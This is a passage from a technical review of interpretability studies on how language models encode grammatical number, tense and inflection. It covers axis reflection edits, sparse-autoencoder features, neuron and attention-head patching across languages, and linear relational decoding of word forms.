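Reversing grammatical number worked in all six. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

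The other two edits had odder results. Agreement improved when Schiffman removed everything except the axis, and erasing the axis pushed the score well below the chance level of 0.5. The attractors probably explain both. If the rest of the hidden state still contains the number of "cabinets", removing it should improve agreement, and a model left with only that information will tend to make the verb agree with the wrong noun. So the axis contains the information that makes the verb agree with the subject, but not all the information about number at that point.

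In each model, the edit worked best near the end of the network, in layer 28 of 32 in Llama and in the last layer of Gemma. Schiffman applied it at the last word of the prompt, just before the verb. By then, the model has presumably identified the subject. The axis may therefore represent the number of the upcoming verb, whereas Hao and Linzen's edits to "author" in the early layers changed the number of the noun.

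Schiffman inverted agreement in free text by repeating the edit as the model wrote. At each step, the model first ran normally. If "is", "are", "was" and "were" were unlikely to come next, Schiffman made no edit. Otherwise, a small trial edit measured how strongly the verb score responded, and a third run used just enough strength to make the opposite verb number more likely. GPT-2 Medium, continuing the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, wrote that "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", although Schiffman had not used "has" and "have" to find the axis.

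Schiffman reports that all six models produced such errors, but the evidence consists of sample passages, so it is hard to tell how often the edit failed. Some of the later mistakes may also have a different cause, since a model that has written "all men is" may continue in the same style without further editing.

Schiffman also argues that the models share the axis. The same prompts' positions on it correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is inevitable, because every model that handles agreement must separate singular prompts from plural ones. But the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for the grammatical number of the subject and the attractor, so the models also rank prompts somewhat similarly by how clearly plural they are.

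### Singular as the default

Solinsky and Pakhomov's work suggests that, at least for nouns, the models they studied do not store singular and plural as mirror images, which is how a reflection treats them. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a list of thousands. Each feature has a strength, usually zero or positive.

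An autoencoder should need two features for a pair of opposites such as singular and plural, because feature strengths are rarely negative. Solinsky and Pakhomov searched the embeddings of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b for features that affect the verb. All the features they list, except one in Llama, are strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. They conclude that these models mark the plural and treat a noun without the mark as singular. Linguists call such a feature privative. They did find some singular features in Pythia's later layers, but on nouns only in long sentences.

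They then exchanged feature strengths between pairs of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". The table gives the share of the difference in verb preference that this exchange closed, using the most effective embedding feature in each model:

| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 56% | 26% |
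| Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 69% |

Removing the plural from "men" was easier than adding it to "man" in Pythia and Gemma, but harder in Llama. A default singular therefore does not always come with a plural that is easier to remove than to add.

Pythia also has different plural features for different kinds of meaning. One is strongest on words for people, such as "men" and "children", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words connected with art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "saints". An edit computed only from nouns for people might therefore transfer poorly to "lamps". The two larger models each have one dominant plural feature and a few minor ones, which is closer to a general category of number.

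The default also shows in how Pythia carries number from the noun to the verb. Attention heads (covered in the next section) move the plural signal to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word right after the noun. At that last word, the signal mainly suppresses a feature that otherwise favours singular verbs. Pythia also has features that promote plural verbs, but they matter less.

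This is all consistent with Schiffman's single axis. Singular nouns could lie near zero on the axis and plural nouns well above zero. A reflection around the midpoint between the two groups would still swap them, but a reflection around zero would barely move the singular nouns.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that strengthening a certain feature at the end of "The man that the dog sees" reliably made plural verbs more likely. In unedited runs, however, the feature's strength depended on the number of "dog", not "man", so Pythia does not normally use it to make the main verb agree. Because a successful edit shows that a direction can control the verb, but not that it usually does, they also required a feature to differ between singular and plural subjects in unedited runs.

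### Nouns learned from pictures

If number is a general value, a reversal computed from known nouns should also work on new ones. Invented words such as "mucumber" are not ideal for testing this, because a model can treat them like the real words they resemble. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this problem by adding words that have no spelling. They gave two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, a new token for a singular noun and another for its plural. They call these "wug" and "wugs", but the model had no access to the letters and so could not recognise an "-s". The embeddings of the two tokens started as random noise, and training changed only these embeddings.

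One set of training examples paired pictures of an imaginary creature, alone or in a group, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The captions were identical apart from the new word, so only the picture showed its number. The other set had no pictures, and the text showed the number, as in "The wug shook its tail before running away". Each set had just 30 examples. Studdiford and Misra repeated the training from 50 random starting points and tested agreement on 2,800 pairs of sentences with up to three attractors.

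Both versions of the model chose the correct verb more often than chance, even with three attractors and even when they had learned the nouns only from pictures. Their accuracy was lower than with real nouns and fell as the number of attractors rose. In the picture condition, the model had never encountered the new noun with a verb that revealed its number, so it could not have learned agreement for that noun from the words around it.

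Studdiford and Misra took 500 real nouns with their plurals and computed the direction from the average plural embedding to the average singular one. During training, the embedding of "wug" moved towards the singular end of this direction and that of "wugs" towards the plural end. In the smaller model, the pictures moved them about twice as far as the text did.

One reason may be that these models use the same vector for a word as input and as output. To make "wugs" likely after "Look at the" and a picture of several creatures, training has to move the vector for "wugs" closer to a hidden state that already gives plural nouns a higher probability. Studdiford and Misra tested only models with shared vectors, so it is unclear whether models with separate input and output vectors would learn number from pictures in the same way.

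Before adding the new words, the researchers had prepared four interventions on real nouns. One added the difference between the average singular and plural hidden states, and another used a single direction trained to change the verb. All four generally shifted the verb in the intended direction for the new nouns too, with no significant difference between nouns the model had learned from pictures and those it had learned from text. This is a demanding version of the transfer check from the previous section, because the new nouns were not yet in the model when the researchers computed the edits.

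The result is hard to reconcile with a model that stores agreement separately for each noun, but it could reflect either a rule or analogy. The new embeddings ended up close to those of real nouns with the same number, which Studdiford and Misra describe as a form of similarity. This similarity is in the learned vectors rather than the spelling, but a model could still use it to generalize by analogy.

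### From two values to a scale

Some grammatical preferences are a matter of degree. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one structure over the other. Linguists call this preference verb bias. It is a matter of syntax and not of inflection, but it shows whether researchers can set a feature to a chosen value as well as reverse it. In its simplest form, such an edit moves the component along u to a target t:

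h' = h + (t − u · h)u

Setting t = 0 gives erasure, and setting t = −(u · h) gives reflection. In the earlier example, setting t = 0.5 would turn (2, 1) into (1.1, −0.2).

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) applied this idea to three Llama models. People tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just heard, and language models do the same. Zhou and colleagues gave a model several sentences with the same verb and structure, then recorded the hidden state at the verb of one more sentence of the same kind. They averaged ten such recordings and added the result to the hidden state at the verb of a new sentence, presented without any examples. From the middle layers on, this made the model favour the structure of the examples.

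The more strongly the verb in the examples was biased towards the structure with "to", the more the added vector pushed the model towards that structure. Zhou and colleagues used regression to find the direction for verb bias in 2,200 of these vectors and then edited it. When they replaced each bias b, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − b, the relationship reversed, and vectors from verbs biased towards "to" gave the weaker push. When they set all the verbs to the same extreme, the differences between verbs largely disappeared. With only 22 verbs, the regression could have picked up accidental differences between them, but this is less likely because three different edits all had the predicted effect.

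The same vectors also contained a second quantity, which combined the verb's bias with the structure of the examples to measure how unexpected the examples were. In earlier work with real example sentences, Zhou and colleagues had found that unexpected ones influence a model more. Editing the second quantity changed the model's preferences as predicted, but with the unedited vectors, unexpected examples had no extra influence. The information could be read from the vectors, but the model did not use it in this way without the edit. This result and the misleading feature in Pythia are good reasons to check how a model behaves without an edit before drawing conclusions from its behavior with one.

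### The rule stays the same

A model that writes "the keys is" after a reversal still pairs the singular with "is" and the plural with "are". The reversal only gave it the wrong number value for this sentence. No reflection along the number axis could make it produce a new plural verb such as "bes", because that would require editing the rule.

If an edited model writes "the keys is", it can be hard to tell whether the edit made "the keys" singular or changed the verb rule so that plural subjects take "is" and singular subjects take "are". Other words that depend on number can help. If an edit has made "the girls" singular, the model should go on to write "herself", but if only the verb rule has changed, it should still write "themselves".

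The passage from the Declaration of Independence, where "they" remains plural next to "is", doesn't settle whether the edit changed the verb rule. Schiffman's procedure intervened only where one of the four verbs was likely to come next, so the model probably chose "they" without any edit.

The stage at which the edit takes place also matters. Changing "author" in an early layer of BERT alters the number that the verb has to agree with. Schiffman's edit comes later, after the model has identified the subject, and alters the number of the verb itself. Neither edit affects which form belongs to which number.

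## Finding the neurons, attention heads and features that carry grammar

The number axis described in the previous section is a direction in the hidden state, and every component of a layer can contribute to it. Researchers have also tried to trace number, gender and tense to smaller parts of the network, such as single neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features. They can mean quite different things by "locating" grammar in such a part.

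### Three meanings of "located"

A part of a network may be necessary for agreement, so that the model gets verbs wrong without it. It may be sufficient, so that changing it alone changes the verb's form. Or it may be specific to agreement, so that changing it affects nothing else.

Suppose a neuron's activation is high after "the doctors" and low after "the doctor". To test whether agreement depends on the neuron, a researcher fixes its activation at its average and checks whether the model still predicts "observe" after "the doctors". To test whether the neuron is enough to change the verb, the researcher gives the model "the doctor", sets the activation to the high value, and checks whether the prediction changes from "observes" to "observe". To test whether the neuron affects only agreement, the researcher makes the same change in sentences that test something else, such as tense, and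 checks that the predictions stay the same.

A part can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two neurons both signal a plural subject, and either is enough to turn "observes" into "observe", switching off just one has no effect, so neither is necessary. A neuron that makes the model predict a verb of any kind is necessary for agreement, but it doesn't determine whether the verb is "observe" or "observes". Someone editing grammar mainly needs parts that are enough to change it, and those parts must affect only grammar if the edit is to have no side effects.

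### Copying one neuron between two sentences

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) studied agreement with causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias. The method measures how much a change in the input affects the output through one part of the network.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "The doctor near the cars", followed by "observes" or "observe". The measure is the ratio of the two verb probabilities:

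y = p(plural verb | prompt) / p(singular verb | prompt)

A model that handles agreement correctly has a ratio below 1 after "The doctor near the cars" and above 1 after "The doctors near the cars". The relative change between the two is the total effect of swapping the subject. To find one neuron's share, the experimenter runs the plural prompt and saves the neuron's activation, then runs the singular prompt with that activation in place of the original one. The indirect effect of the neuron z is the relative change in the ratio, averaged over many prompts and verbs:

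IE(z) = average of [y(singular prompt, z copied from plural prompt) / y(singular prompt) − 1]

The following numbers are invented:

| Run | p("observes") | p("observe") | Ratio y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor near the cars" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| "The doctors near the cars" | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 |
| "The doctor near the cars", one neuron copied | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

The total effect is 10 / 0.25 − 1 = 39, and the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1. The copy doubled the ratio, but the model still gives "observes" the higher probability. A neuron with a positive indirect effect therefore shifts the ratio in the right direction but may not change which verb form is more likely. A few sentences with very large ratios can dominate an average of this measure, because the ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero.

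### Agreement neurons

The search for neurons that carry grammar began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues changed the activations of single units in these networks and tested the effect on subject-verb agreement. According to Mueller and colleagues, the 2019 study found that only a few units handle agreement, and it also found signs of separate mechanisms for verbs close to the subject and verbs further away.

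Finlayson and colleagues looked for the same division in transformers, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a token's hidden state, not an MLP neuron as described in the first section. When the verb directly followed the subject, the indirect effects of the strongest neurons grew from layer to layer up to the top. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms.

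A simpler explanation is that a single mechanism produces both patterns. GPT-2 computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token, so if copying an activation in the final layer has no effect, the activation must belong to an earlier token, presumably the subject. By that layer, attention can no longer move the subject's number to the end of the prompt. When the subject is the last token, its final hidden state determines the prediction directly, so the effect should be large. This does not explain why Mueller and colleagues also found two patterns in BERT-type models, which predict the verb at a separate position even when it directly follows the subject. They leave open whether there are two mechanisms or one whose output the model uses in different ways.

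In every sentence structure, GPT-2 also favored the correct verb by a larger margin after plural subjects than after singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it treats plural verbs as the default. In the models that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied, the default for nouns was the singular. These findings are consistent because English adds "-s" to plural nouns and singular verbs, so the default in both cases is the form without an ending.

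Finlayson and colleagues found that the neurons with the largest effects overlapped more between similar sentence structures than between dissimilar ones. However, they show this for layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the layer that best matched their expectations, and the best of many layers will match somewhat by chance. In larger models, the peak effects were lower and spread over more layers, which suggests that single neurons matter less in those models.

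### Neurons shared between languages

Of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% deal only with English. But multilingual models are useful for testing what a neuron represents. If the same neuron affects English "observes" and its French equivalent, it cannot be tied to particular words.

Mueller and colleagues tested English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish in two multilingual models, XGLM, which generates text from left to right, and a multilingual version of BERT. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement for each language and sentence structure. In XGLM, English and French shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance, and other language pairs looked similar. In multilingual BERT, most of the overlaps were not significant. Even in XGLM, two languages shared far fewer neurons than two English sentence structures did, so most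 agreement neurons affected only one language.

They also checked whether these neurons respond to any word that predicts the next one. One control swapped words in fixed pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and another used plausible descriptions such as red apples and square televisions. The neurons with the largest effects on these predictions were almost entirely different from the agreement neurons. This is some evidence that the agreement neurons are used only for grammar, although two controls in English cannot rule out other uses.

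Single neurons had limited effects, so Mueller and colleagues copied their activations in batches, starting with the strongest neurons. In XGLM, on English sentences where the verb directly follows the subject, copying 4.5% of the neurons (about 1,150 of 25,600) matched the effect of replacing the subject. The effect grew until they had copied 16.5%, then declined because most of the remaining neurons shifted the model slightly towards the wrong verb. When a relative clause stood between subject and verb, almost every batch added to the effect, so information about the subject was spread over most of the network.

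In multilingual BERT, swapping the subject of these simple sentences had almost no total effect, while copying the activations of only the most effective neurons had an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues infer that the model is more sensitive to grammar than its output suggests, because other neurons interfere. They may be right, but the experiment also puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, with the most effective neurons set to their values for "doctors" and all others to their values for "doctor".

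### A head that writes number and a neuron that reads it

Knowing which neurons have large effects does not explain how the subject's number reaches the verb, so researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that produce a behaviour together, with an account of what each one contributes. The main tool is activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used on split words. It works like the neuron copying above, but can copy a component of any size, such as a whole hidden state, an MLP or one attention head. Experimenters usually measure the result by the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the verbs' probability ratio, so extreme sentences distort the average less than they would if the ratio itself were averaged. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language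 Models* (2026), patching cannot overfit to the examples because, unlike methods that train a direction or a probe, it involves no training.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced grammatical number through Gemma 2B in sentences with a relative clause between the subject and verb. Patching the subject's hidden state in an early layer changed the verb. At layer 13, attention moved the number information to the last token, where head 7 of that layer had the largest effect of any head. One head in layer 17 also favoured the correct verb, and another worked against it.

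The MLP in layer 13 then used the signal, mostly through neuron 2069. Neurons in Gemma's MLPs can take large negative as well as positive values. Positive values of this neuron raised the scores of "are" and "were", and negative values raised those of "is", "has" and "was". To trace the neuron's input, Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the output of head 7 by the neuron's input weights. The product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so the head supplies the signal that makes the neuron favor singular or plural verbs.

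The same head and neuron played the same role in Spanish sentences, along with some neurons in a later layer that were specific to languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction along which the head's output varied most in English and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction in sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular verbs. In an example they give, the likely next words other than verbs hardly changed.

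This shows that the head's output is enough to set the verb's number in two languages if the added vector is long enough. The researchers chose the vector's length using separate sentences. They did not test whether the model depends on the head by removing it, and the second helpful head might be able to replace it. They found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed only plural Spanish verbs. All three models belong to one family, and the English and Spanish test verbs were forms of "to be" and "to have", which are very frequent and irregular.

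Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in GPT-2's attention heads. One possible reason is that they compared their result with work on attention weights, which determine how much a head attends to each token. Replacing "doctor" with "doctors" should hardly change these weights, only the information the head copies. Patching a head's output measures the effect of that change in information.

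### Agreement heads in 29 languages

English and Spanish are related, and both have agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. In 24 of the languages, verbs change with the person and number of the subject. In four others, including Chinese, the tested verbs do not change. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own ending.

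The prompts resemble a grammar exercise. They name a verb, ask for its present tense and end with a pronoun such as "I" or "she". Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, and only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each attention head, they copied its output from the run with one pronoun into the run with the other and computed

recovery = (d_patched − d_other) / (d_original − d_other)

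where d is the logit of the ending that fits the original pronoun minus the logit of the ending that fits the other pronoun. If d is 3 with the original pronoun, −2 with the other one and −1 after patching, the head has recovered 1/5 of the difference. The calculation yields a map of all heads for each language, and Gidi and colleagues correlated these maps between languages within each model.

In all model families, languages with agreement had clearly similar maps, even when they were not closely related. The maps of languages without agreement resembled these less. English's map was closer to those of languages with agreement when the contrast involved its third-person ending. Heads that were important in two languages also divided their attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt.

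The contrast between languages with and without agreement is less informative than it looks. In Chinese the two pronouns require the same verb form, so patching has no difference in form to restore. Gidi and colleagues instead measured the change in the logit of the one correct form, which can reflect many things besides agreement. The finding for English avoids part of this problem because it compares cases within one language. Some of the similarity in head use could also come from the similar prompts, since the model may use the same heads for any exercise of this kind. The correlations also ignore whether a head helps or hinders the correct form, so they show that languages use heads in the same places, but not that the heads do the same thing.

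Languages share heads, but most of Mueller and colleagues' neurons served only one language. The models and tasks were different, but the choice of unit may also help explain the contrast. A direction in the hidden state usually involves many entries. If each entry contributes only a little, two languages could use nearly the same direction for plural and still differ in which entries rank highest, so a list of the 30 strongest neurons is a poor way to detect a shared direction.

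### Features instead of neurons

Many single neurons also respond to unrelated things, so editing one of them would change much more than grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Sparse autoencoders, which Solinsky and Pakhomov used to find plural features, are meant to provide better units. Written out, the sum of features for a hidden state x is

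x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + ε

where b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes ε small while keeping most strengths at zero. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature represents by examining the texts in which it is strong.

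Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English, and Aya-23-8B, which its makers designed for 23 languages. They also trained probes for categories such as gender, number and tense in each language. To find the features behind a probe's answer, they could have changed each feature separately, but with thousands of features this would take too long. They used an approximation instead, which multiplies the slope of the probe's score with respect to a feature by the amount the feature would change:

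effect ≈ slope × (new strength − old strength)

For each language and category, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 features with the largest effects. Languages shared up to 50% of these, and one feature was in the top 32 for all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama, removing every feature in the top 32 of at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy to 61%. Removing only the quarter that most languages shared reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on a small set of multilingual features, but the model may not, since they mention that some features with a strong effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

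To test the effect on writing, one study had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while setting a single feature, chosen by hand for each grammatical category, to a multiple of its highest observed strength. In many cases this changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely changed the other categories. For some categories, one feature was not enough. The best strength depended on the category and the language, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

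Some of the features are shared between grammatical categories. Pairs of values, such as past tense and plural number, shared an average of 14% of their multilingual features, but masculine gender and singular number shared 41%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the larger overlap to words such as French "il" (he), which mark both. Editing one of these shared features to change number could therefore also affect gender.

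### When the most important features are the wrong ones

A researcher who wants to edit agreement has to choose among thousands of features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it can be badly misleading to rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions.

In many models, a few entries of the hidden state take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations give attention heads a token to focus on when nothing else is relevant. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the ten models lies along one direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce this direction accurately, but can do so with many different combinations of features that each point partly along it and cancel each other out elsewhere. Removing one of these features means the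 others no longer cancel out, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature seem important. When Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder on GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in it.

They used agreement to test whether a better ranking would find more useful features. From the 50 top-ranked features they selected up to five that pushed most strongly towards the other verb. They then changed the original hidden state h towards that of a sentence whose subject had the opposite number:

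h' = h + λ × sum of [(strength in the other sentence − strength in the original) × feature direction]

With λ = 1 the edit copies the strengths exactly, and with λ = 2 it doubles the change. To count as a success, an edit had to make the model switch between "is" and "are", but leave the verb unchanged when the other sentence differed only in a noun that was not the subject. The test sentences used different words and templates from those used to select the features. In the corrected ranking, Delisle and Tan left out all features that point noticeably along the dominant direction.

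| Model | Usual ranking, λ = 1 | Corrected ranking, λ = 1 | Corrected ranking, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

Editing random features never worked. In the four models where the edit worked, editing one feature did almost as well as editing five, so a single feature in each autoencoder was enough to change the verb in some sentences. The usual ranking had already found this feature in Gemma-2-2B, which has less extreme activations. In the other models, removing the top-ranked features made predictions much worse, but those features were no use for changing agreement.

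The distortion affects only the ranking of the grammar features, which the autoencoders did contain. It probably matters little for Brinkmann and colleagues, who ranked features by their effect on grammatical probes. In a second version of the agreement test, either ranking gave a success rate of about 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of their model.

### Little grouping by word family in the embeddings

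If "run", "runs" and "running" had similar embeddings, a change to one of them might extend to the others from the start of the network. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked for this similarity in six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters. A word's nearest neighbours were mostly the same word written differently. In DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens closest to "run" were variants with a capital letter, a space or a full stop, while "running", "runner" and "ran" were not near the top. By a strict count, fewer than 30% of a word's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its word family.

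Shravan also found that the first two layers of a model with 124 million parameters did not build such groups either, but warns that this may not hold for larger models. The finding about embeddings does not have this limitation, but Shravan has an interest in showing the weaknesses of embedding tables because he is proposing a replacement for them.

The result can be consistent with Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding of plural features in embeddings, because the distance between two embeddings depends on everything they contain, including spelling, meaning and frequency. The embedding of "dogs" can be closer to that of "Dogs" than to those of "cats" or "dog", even if the difference between singular and plural points in the same direction for all nouns. Shravan's test concerns the forms of one lemma, while a number direction concerns one feature across many lemmas. Editing the embedding of "run"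 would therefore be unlikely to change "running" as well, which is convenient when changing a single word but a problem when changing a whole paradigm.

### Which sense of "located" the evidence supports

| Part | Needed? | Enough? | Serves grammar alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement neurons in XGLM | Not tested by removal | In groups of about a thousand, in simple English sentences | Separate from neurons for word pairs and plausible descriptions |
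| Head 7 of layer 13 in Gemma 2B | Not tested by removal | Yes, in English and Spanish, with a suitable strength | Other likely words hardly changed in an example |
| Agreement heads in 29 languages | Not tested by removal | Each recovers part of the contrast | Not tested |
| Multilingual features in Llama-3-8B | Yes, for probes | Often, at exaggerated strengths | Mostly, but number and gender overlap |
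| Agreement features in Gemma-2-2B | Not tested for agreement | In about two thirds of sentences | Number of other nouns did not affect the verb |

The strongest evidence is that changing certain parts of a model is enough to change its grammar, which is what matters most for editing. There is little evidence that a model needs any particular part for agreement, and such evidence may be hard to find because another head or neuron can take over. Setting a part to a new value is therefore a more promising edit than removing it.

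Most of these parts represent the value of a grammatical feature, such as plural. Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B is different because its output weights connect that value to particular forms, including "are" and "were". Reversing those weights would be closer to editing a rule than anything Ferrando and Costa-jussà tried, but it would also affect Spanish, and other neurons would still make the old forms more likely.

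## From stem to inflected form

A model that has detected that the context calls for the past tense of "walk" still has to produce "walked". The edits in the last two sections mostly do not change this step. A rule edit must change it, so researchers need a description of how the network turns a word into its inflected form.

### Replacing many layers with one matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how complicated such a step really is. They studied 47 relations between a subject and an object. "Miles Davis plays the" leads to "trumpet", and "What is the past tense of close? It is" leads to "closed". For each relation, s is the hidden state of the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. Everything the layers in between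 do to get from s to o is a function F, so o = F(s). F involves many attention heads and MLPs, and nothing guarantees that it is simple. For some relations, though, it turns out to be close to

o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. This approximation is called linear relational decoding.

Hernandez and colleagues do not train W. They compute it from the model's derivatives. For one example subject sᵢ, a matrix Jᵢ contains the slopes, which show how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. Near sᵢ, the function is roughly a straight line:

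F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) = Jᵢs + [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Averaging Jᵢ over eight examples gives W, and averaging the term in square brackets gives b.

A toy version has hidden states with two entries and the true function F(x, y) = (2x + 1, y + 0.1y²). A researcher who does not know this formula can still measure outputs and slopes for two verbs:

| Verb | s | o | Slopes | o minus slopes times s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
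| walk | (1, 3) | (3, 3.9) | 2 and 1.6 | (1, −0.9) |
| jump | (3, 1) | (7, 1.1) | 2 and 1.2 | (1, −0.1) |
| Average | | | 2 and 1.4 | (1, −0.5) |

Each output entry here depends on only one input entry, so W has 2 and 1.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a third verb, "play", with s = (0, 4), the approximation gives (2 × 0 + 1, 1.4 × 4 − 0.5) = (1, 5.1). The true output is (1, 5.6). If the stored token vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "walked", (1, 0) for "jumped" and (0, 1) for "played", their scores under the approximation are 4.68, 1 and 5.1. "Played" scores highest, as it does with the true output, so the error of 0.5 doesn't change the predicted word.

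Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the approximation and the full model rank the same token first. Hernandez and colleagues measured it only on examples that the full model answers correctly.

The slopes measured in real models are too shallow, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to the way transformers rescale hidden states between steps. They therefore multiply W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J). *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains that without this correction, the part of the formula that is the same for every subject dominates, so the approximation gives much the same answer for all of them.

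### Word forms against facts

Some of the results for GPT-J were:

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 93% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% |

The model could name the fathers and CEOs correctly, so the low scores mean that it retrieves them in some less linear way. Lucky guessing can't explain the high scores for word forms, because each of the 76 verbs has a different past tense.

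These are only three inflectional relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to many more. They adapted the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which covers inflection, the derivation of new words, word meaning and factual knowledge. They used eight pairs to compute W and b for each relation and tested the approximation on the rest. They also tested a simpler version that drops b altogether:

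| Relations in GPT-J | With b | W alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 95% | 90% |
| All other relations tested | 61% | 40% |

These figures are slightly too high because Xia and Kalita used the best result from several layers for each relation. That would not explain the gap between morphology and the other relations.

The constant b pushes every output in the same direction. For a relation such as the colours of things, b can move the output towards colour words in general, which is much of what the relation requires for bananas and tomatoes alike. The plural of a noun depends almost entirely on which noun it is, so b helps less. In the toy example, W alone gives the right past tense for all three verbs. The exceptions in Xia and Kalita's data fit this explanation. Relations that add a prefix benefited more from b, and the "un-" words in the test set begin with only seven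 different tokens, so a constant push towards "un" gets many of them right.

Xia and Kalita also tried the opposite simplification, adding a constant vector to the hidden state without multiplying the state by anything. They report in the main text that this could not reproduce morphology, but they write the reverse in an appendix caption, evidently by mistake. If the main text is right, the model does not get from "walk" to "walked" by adding a fixed "past" vector to the hidden state of "walk".

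Results for Llama-7b were similar in English. Xia and Kalita also tested this model on noun plurals and the colours of things in eight other languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build long words from many suffixes. In their averages for German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, removing b lowered faithfulness from 68% to 56% for plurals and from 70% to 19% for colours. The contrast between the two relations therefore also appears outside English, but the scores for plurals are well below the English average for morphology. With only one morphological relation per language, it is hard to tell whether the tokenizer, the prompts or the languages themselves explain the lower scores.

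### A rule or a map over known words

A matrix that maps dozens of unseen nouns to their plurals is general in the way a rule is, but it cannot be the grammar-book rule of adding "-s", because it maps "child" to "children" and "woman" to "women" as well as "society" to "societies". It seems to map each noun to whichever token the model uses as its plural, regardless of how the plural is spelled. A dual-mechanism account would assign "societies" to a rule and "children" to memory, but here one linear map covers both. That fits a network that stores the forms individually but arranges them so that the same transformation leads from any singular to its plural.

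Work on facts gives another reason to suspect that the model stores inflected forms. Rohweder and colleagues asked why faithfulness varies so much between relations. They put names into a prompt that specifies no particular relation, "… is known for", and computed a linear readout of what the model was ready to output about each name. The higher this readout ranked the model's answer for a relation, the more faithful the linear approximation of that relation tended to be (correlation 0.74 across 28 relations). In their view, an answer is linearly decodable largely because earlier layers have already attached it to the subject. If verbs work the same way, the hidden state of "walk" already contains "walked", and W retrieves the form instead of building it. They left out relations between words, since "walk is known for" makes no sense, so nobody has checked this for the past tense.

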